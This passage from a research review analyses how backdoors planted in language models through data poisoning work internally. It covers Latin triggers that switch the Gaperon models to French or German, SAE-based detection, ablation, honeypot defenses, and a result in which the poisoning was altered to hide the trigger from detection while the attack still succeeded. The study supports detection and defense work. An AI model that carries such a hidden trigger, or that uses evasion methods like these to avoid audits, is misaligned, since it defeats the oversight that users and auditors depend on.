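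The MLP patches in these layers also used random noise as the corruption. With noise, the last position appeared to have almost no signal through layer 2 and only 1% at layer 3. With neutral words instead, nearly half of the signal was there by the end of layer 3, and the vector at that point includes the output of the first four MLPs. Kulumba and colleagues repeated the MLP test with neutral words only for the last layer, so they may have tested the early MLPs under conditions in which an early signal couldn't take effect.

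The larger gap is that MLPs were patched only at the last position. An MLP at one of the first eight trigger tokens can detect that token or the word it completes, and attention can then carry the result to the last position. Patching the MLP at the last position would miss this earlier contribution, and the effect would be attributed to the attention head that carried the result.

There is good reason to expect MLPs to act there. The trigger depends strictly on the order of tokens within each word, so the model has to combine those tokens. Busigin and Pinter found that ordinary models use both attention and early MLPs to do this. Each Latin word in the trigger has three tokens. If the Gaperon model treats these words like ordinary ones, early MLPs help to combine their tokens at the third, sixth and ninth trigger tokens. A test at the last position covers only the ninth.

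### Differences from GPT-2 Medium

The early timing that Lamparth and Reuel found in GPT-2 Medium recurs in the Gaperon models, but the early work that patching has identified there is done by attention. Size is only one of many differences between the models that could explain this:

| | GPT-2 Medium | Gaperon 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | During fine-tuning, 3% of samples, three passes | During pretraining, 25,600 samples per trigger, each seen once |
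| Trigger | Familiar English words, such as "albert and james" | Three Latin words, split into nine tokens |
| Response | A toxic sentence later in the text | A switch to French at the next word |
| Strength | Average toxicity of 0.29 | 98.9% of texts switch |
| Position information | Learned vectors for absolute positions | Rotary embeddings |
| Main test | Replacing a module's output with an average | Restoring activations at the last position |

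How each model encodes position could affect when it combines its trigger words. In Busigin and Pinter's tests, models with learned position vectors assembled words later, so GPT-2 Medium might also combine its trigger words later, even if the mechanism is the same.

The responses also begin at different distances from the trigger. In the Gaperon tests, the response begins right where the trigger ends, so once the model has combined the trigger's parts, the signal can stay at one position until the last layer. In GPT-2 Medium, attention has to carry the signal from the trigger to a later sentence. If anything, the greater distance should make attention more important in GPT-2 Medium, so it doesn't explain why the ablations there pointed to MLPs.

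The results for the two models could differ because the tests differ. An ablation that replaces an MLP's output throughout the prompt also changes its output at the trigger words, so it can detect a contribution that patching only the last position would miss. Early MLPs could therefore have the same role in both models but stand out only in GPT-2 Medium.

Two experiments on the 8B model would test this directly. The first would replace the trigger with neutral words, then restore the MLP outputs of layers 0 to 7 at each of the nine trigger token positions, separately and together. The second would keep the trigger and replace the same outputs with averages at the trigger tokens only. Since the rest of the prompt would be intact, a loss of the French response would be harder to attribute to general damage than it was in GPT-2 Medium.

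## Whether components that signal the trigger also control the response

A component can react to a trigger without influencing the model's response. If an early MLP's output differs between triggered and ordinary prompts, the MLP may be detecting the trigger for later layers to use. Its output may also differ simply because it varies with every word, with no later layer using the difference. Distinguishing these possibilities requires testing both whether the component's activity identifies triggered prompts and whether changing that activity changes the response. Antoun and colleagues ran both tests on the Gaperon models.

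### Splitting activations into features

They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that learn to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For a vector $x$, the SAE calculates an activation $h_j \ge 0$ for each feature $j$ in the dictionary, and most of these are zero. It then rebuilds the vector as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j h_j d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is the feature's direction and $b$ is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. The dictionaries for the 8B model had 32,768 or 131,072 features, with a target of one or five active features per token. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one property of the text, such as the presence of the trigger, even if no single neuron does.

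Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream after a layer. To find features that signal a trigger, they compared 5,000 English prompts ending in the trigger with 10,000 translation requests and 100,000 samples of trigger-free pretraining text. The translation requests help exclude features that respond to translation or the target language in general.

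They scored each feature by F1, which combines precision (the share of its firings that occur on triggers) with recall (the share of triggers on which it fires):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

This score is demanding because the pretraining samples contain about 100 million tokens. A feature that fires on all 5,000 triggers and on 5,000 other tokens has an F1 of only 0.67, even though it fires on one ordinary token in 20,000.

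They then tested up to ten of the highest-scoring features from each SAE in two ways. For ablation, they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, set the selected features to zero, and measured how much the rate of switching to French or German fell. For steering, they added one feature's direction to the activations on prompts without the trigger and measured how often the model switched. Each test used 100 prompts.

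### Detection without control at layer 15

The next table covers layer 15 (counting from 0) of the 8B model, halfway through its 32 layers. Each row summarizes four SAEs with different settings. Triggered examples made up about 1% of their training text, compared with 0.02% of the ordinary pretraining mixture.

| Site | Trigger | F1 of the best feature | Switches under steering | Drop under ablation |
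|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | French | 0.35–1.00 | 1–2% | 0–2 points |
| MLP | French | 1.00 | 1–2% | 0–2 points |
| Residual stream | French | 1.00 | 1–89% | 61–79 points |
| Attention | German | 0.91–1.00 | 0% | 0–1 point |
| MLP | German | 1.00 | 0% | 0–4 points |
| Residual stream | German | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

Every MLP SAE had a feature that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, yet intervening on the selected features barely affected the language switch. The same was true of several attention features. By contrast, ablating residual-stream features lowered the French rate from 82% to 3% with one SAE and the German rate from 92% to zero with two. Steering was less successful. It induced French on 89% of prompts with one residual SAE but on at most 4% with the other three, and it never induced German.

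The ablation figures leave out two of the four residual SAEs for each trigger. Those SAEs' reconstructions alone stopped most of the switching, so removing features would have shown little about the features' effect.

A comparison between the residual stream and a single MLP's output favors the residual stream, because the MLP's output is only one addition to it. Suppose the trigger signal in the stream has size 10 by layer 15, and the MLP there adds 0.5 only when the signal is present. A feature that reads this MLP's output can identify every triggered prompt, but removing the feature only lowers the signal from 10.5 to 10. A module whose output reliably differs on triggered prompts can therefore have little control over the response if it supplies little of the signal.

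An MLP at layer 15 is also unlikely to affect the response, because in the patching experiments on the same model, most of the French signal had reached the last position by layer 8. The MLP features at layer 15 could therefore fail to control the response whether or not early MLPs detect the trigger.

Antoun and colleagues trained no SAEs on early MLPs. Their attention and MLP SAEs cover layers 8 and 12 of the 1B model's 16 layers, and layers 15 and 26 of the 8B model's 32, all at least halfway through. Only the residual-stream SAEs cover the early layers, from layer 1 onward. The study therefore doesn't test the modules that Lamparth and Reuel identified by mean ablation. It also leaves the question open for the largest Gaperon model, the 24B, because SAE training on it did not reliably converge.

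MLP neurons chosen by their activity can control a backdoor when many are changed together. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) search every layer for MLP neurons whose average activation changes sharply when a trigger is present, then shrink those neurons' weights. They report that intervening on 0.1% of neurons lowers the attack success rate by more than 95% in relative terms, while the models keep about 97% of their performance on ordinary benchmarks. Antoun and colleagues intervened on only one layer at a time, so other layers could have compensated. But some of the neurons Li and colleagues select may respond to the coming harmful answer rather than detect the trigger, and it is unclear from the total how many are in early layers.

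### Weak detectors that control the response

A component can also control the response without a high detection score. The following results come from SAEs trained on the ordinary pretraining mixture. Each value is the best that Antoun and colleagues found across all three sites, and the values in a row may come from different SAEs.

| Model and layer | Trigger | F1 | Switches under steering | Drop under ablation |
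|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, layer 8 | French | 0.87 | 98% | 5 points |
| 1B, layer 8 | German | 0.85 | 24% | 4 points |
| 1B, layer 12 | French | 0.22 | 28% | 2 points |
| 1B, layer 12 | German | 0.25 | 4% | 86 points |
| 8B, layer 15 | French | 0.95 | 95% | 38 points |
| 8B, layer 15 | German | 0.95 | 7% | 2 points |
| 8B, layer 26 | French | 0.30 | 5% | 6 points |
| 8B, layer 26 | German | 0.27 | 0% | 62 points |

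At layer 12 of the 1B model, no feature had an F1 above 0.25 for the German trigger, but ablation lowered the German rate by 86 points. An auditor who kept only features with a high F1 would have missed this effect. The score is low partly because F1 is demanding. A feature that fired on every trigger would score only 0.25 if it also fired on 0.03% of ordinary tokens, or about 30,000.

Ablation using the residual-stream SAEs trained with extra triggered examples worked in early layers. In the 1B model, it lowered the French rate by at least 80 points at every layer from 2 to 8 where the test was valid. In the 8B model, it was effective through much of the early and middle layers. This agrees with the early timing found by patching, but neither result shows whether attention or MLPs produced the signal.

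Ablation no longer reduced French responses in the last layer of the 8B model. Gradients suggested that three features there contributed strongly to the preference for French, and the best detector among them mostly promoted common French words. Yet the French rate rose from 71% to 77% after all three were removed. Antoun and colleagues interpret these features as traces of a language choice the model has already made.

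### Limits of the two interventions

Removing a feature can remove more than the trigger signal. The residual SAEs with the largest drops at layer 15 had a target of one active feature per token. If only one or two features were active at the last trigger token, setting them to zero would leave little except the constant $b$. The test would then resemble corrupting the whole last position, which Kulumba and colleagues had already shown to stop the switch. In the strongest examples, the model still continued in English on 89% of the French-trigger prompts and 97% of the German-trigger prompts, so it had not broken down completely. Testing the same ablation on other tasks would show how specific its effect is.

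Steering has nearly the opposite weakness. Antoun and colleagues scaled each addition by an estimate of the feature's highest activation on prompts *without* the trigger. A feature that never fires on those prompts, such as a perfect trigger detector, could get a scale close to zero, and steering would then hardly test it. This can't explain why MLP and attention features failed under ablation, which doesn't use that scale.

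The scaling could also help explain the weak results for German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the models saw too little German for one direction to induce it. But one feature of an SAE they trained on text without triggers made the 8B model write German on 93% of prompts, so a suitable direction can induce German in that model. The features selected for their response to the trigger may have had the wrong direction or too small a scale.

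### A defense based on early layers

Other studies only read activations, or use them to sort training data, and disagree about where triggered inputs first look different from clean ones. The earliest evidence comes from Tang and colleagues, whose small classifier could identify poisoned samples using activations from layers 0 to 4 of a frozen RoBERTa model. The same layers were much less useful for judging the sentiment of clean samples. Tang and colleagues used this contrast to build a defense for models fine-tuned on possibly poisoned data.

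One defense attaches a decoy classifier, called a honeypot, to the output of an early layer and trains it alongside the main classifier. The honeypot quickly learns the poisoned samples. For each sample, the method divides the honeypot's loss by the main classifier's recent average loss, and the main classifier trains only on samples whose ratio is above 0.1. If the main classifier's average loss is 0.5, a sample with a honeypot loss of 0.02 has a ratio of 0.04 and is excluded, while one with a honeypot loss of 0.4 has a ratio of 0.8 and is used. The defender discards the honeypot after training.

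On film reviews, the defense lowered the attack success rate, the share of triggered texts that receive the attacker's label, from 100% to 7% for an inserted word and 8% for an inserted sentence. The rate was still 21% for biblical style and 23% for an unusual sentence structure. With word triggers, the honeypot worked well at layers 0 to 3 but less well at layers 4 to 6, where clean samples are probably also easier to learn.

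The defense confirms that early layers provide enough information to sort the training data. But like the original classifier experiment, it doesn't show where an undefended model would detect the trigger.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, argue that such defenses benefit from starting with a clean pretrained model. Poisoned images formed a fairly separate group in an image classifier pretrained on clean data, but were mixed with clean images in one trained from scratch. Zhu and colleagues therefore add a short branch from the input to the final classifier, alongside the main network, and remove it after training. Early in training, the branch learned the backdoor more readily than the main network did, although it was worse at classifying clean images. A backdoor may therefore favor simple routes, even ones that bypass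 the main network's early layers.

### Comparisons that find a later difference

Li and colleagues compared three groups of prompts in a backdoored Llama-2-7B-Chat: harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with a trigger that makes the model answer them. At layer 1, the two harmful groups looked very similar and were far from the harmless one. By layers 11 and 21, the triggered prompts had moved away from the other harmful prompts and toward the harmless ones. At layer 31, they were more similar to the harmless prompts than to the harmful ones without the trigger.

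The similarity at layer 1 is compatible with Tang and colleagues' result. Li and colleagues compared whole vectors, which could hide a small difference, whereas Tang and colleagues trained a classifier to find any useful difference. For example, suppose two vectors share a component of length 10, and the trigger adds to one of them a component of length 1 at right angles to the shared one. Their cosine similarity is still $10/\sqrt{101} \approx 0.995$, but a classifier that uses only the new component can separate them.

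The later divergence may reflect the coming response more than the trigger, because a model about to answer a harmful request is in some ways preparing to respond as it would to a harmless one. The same may be true of Anthropic's measurements at the last token.

In *When Backdoors Speak*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA 3-8B to label film reviews as positive when the word "random" appeared at the end. To see how the prediction forms across layers, they used the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a learned correction for each layer, at the point where the model names the sentiment. The highest next-token probability diverged in the later layers, where it was lower for poisoned reviews than for clean ones. They conclude that the label emerges later when the trigger is present.

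The summary measure doesn't fully support a claim about when the label emerges. It multiplies the label's probability at each of the last ten layers by the layer number and averages the results. In a 32-layer model, a label with probability 1 throughout those layers scores 27.5, while one that reaches probability 1 only in the last two scores 6.3. A label that appears early but with low probability can also score 6.3. The lower average for poisoned reviews could therefore mean that the label emerges later, that the model is less confident in it, or both.

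In either case, the tuned lens shows when the response becomes visible, but it doesn't identify the component that detected "random". Its results are still useful for finding triggered inputs. A simple classifier that used the highest probability at each layer distinguished clean from poisoned reviews with 98.8% accuracy.

### Controls for the words themselves

A difference between triggered and clean prompts that is readable at layer 1 is weak evidence that the model detects the trigger there. Prompts that contain different words already differ in their embeddings, and attention spreads traces of that difference to later positions, even in a model with random weights. If a head attends equally to 50 tokens, replacing one of them shifts the head's average by one fiftieth of the difference between the old and new tokens' vectors. A trained classifier can pick up this shift if it is consistent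 enough.

Scrambling the trigger helps test whether a signal comes from the tokens themselves, because it changes only their order. Kulumba and colleagues scrambled the Latin trigger and applied their classifiers for French and English text. At layer 0, the classifier gave the scrambled phrase about a 50% probability of being French, but by layer 4 this had fallen below 10%. The scrambled phrase rarely makes the model prefer French, so the layer 0 result came from the tokens themselves. Someone who tested only the real trigger could easily mistake such a result for the start of the backdoor.

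The same classifiers missed the real trigger's signal in later layers, so a classifier's failure to detect a signal is also only weak evidence that the signal is absent. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* similarly warns that a search for unusual activations may miss a backdoor planted in pretraining if the backdoor works through ordinary language components.

Fake triggers, like those in the experiments comparing the three Gaperon models, are another control. Antoun and colleagues used neither fake nor scrambled triggers as controls. A feature that responds to the end of "Magnificat", or to any Latin phrase after English text, could therefore get an F1 close to 1 without recognizing the whole trigger.

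In one residual-stream SAE at layer 15, the same feature was the best detector of both the French and the German trigger, with an F1 of 0.999 for each. Antoun and colleagues found that the two triggers shared at least one strong detector in 13 of the 27 layers they could compare in the 8B model, whereas they shared none in the 10 layers compared in the 1B model. They suggest that the larger model has a reusable component for detecting triggers. But both triggers are Latin, so a feature for Latin phrases would produce the same overlap. Testing the features on fake Latin triggers could distinguish the two explanations.

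A fake trigger is less familiar to the model than the real one, which appeared in thousands of training samples. Khilar used a stricter control, training models on decoy phrases that shared some of the trigger's wording but were paired with honest answers. A component that responds to the trigger but not to a decoy is more likely to track the condition for the backdoored response than to track how familiar the phrase is.

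Even a signal that passes this control may be unnecessary for the backdoor. Khilar found that undoing the early weight changes that reveal a trigger leaves the backdoor almost intact. Khilar then penalized the trace left by these changes during poisoning. The detection method failed to identify the trigger at every penalty strength tried, but the attack still succeeded on every triggered prompt.
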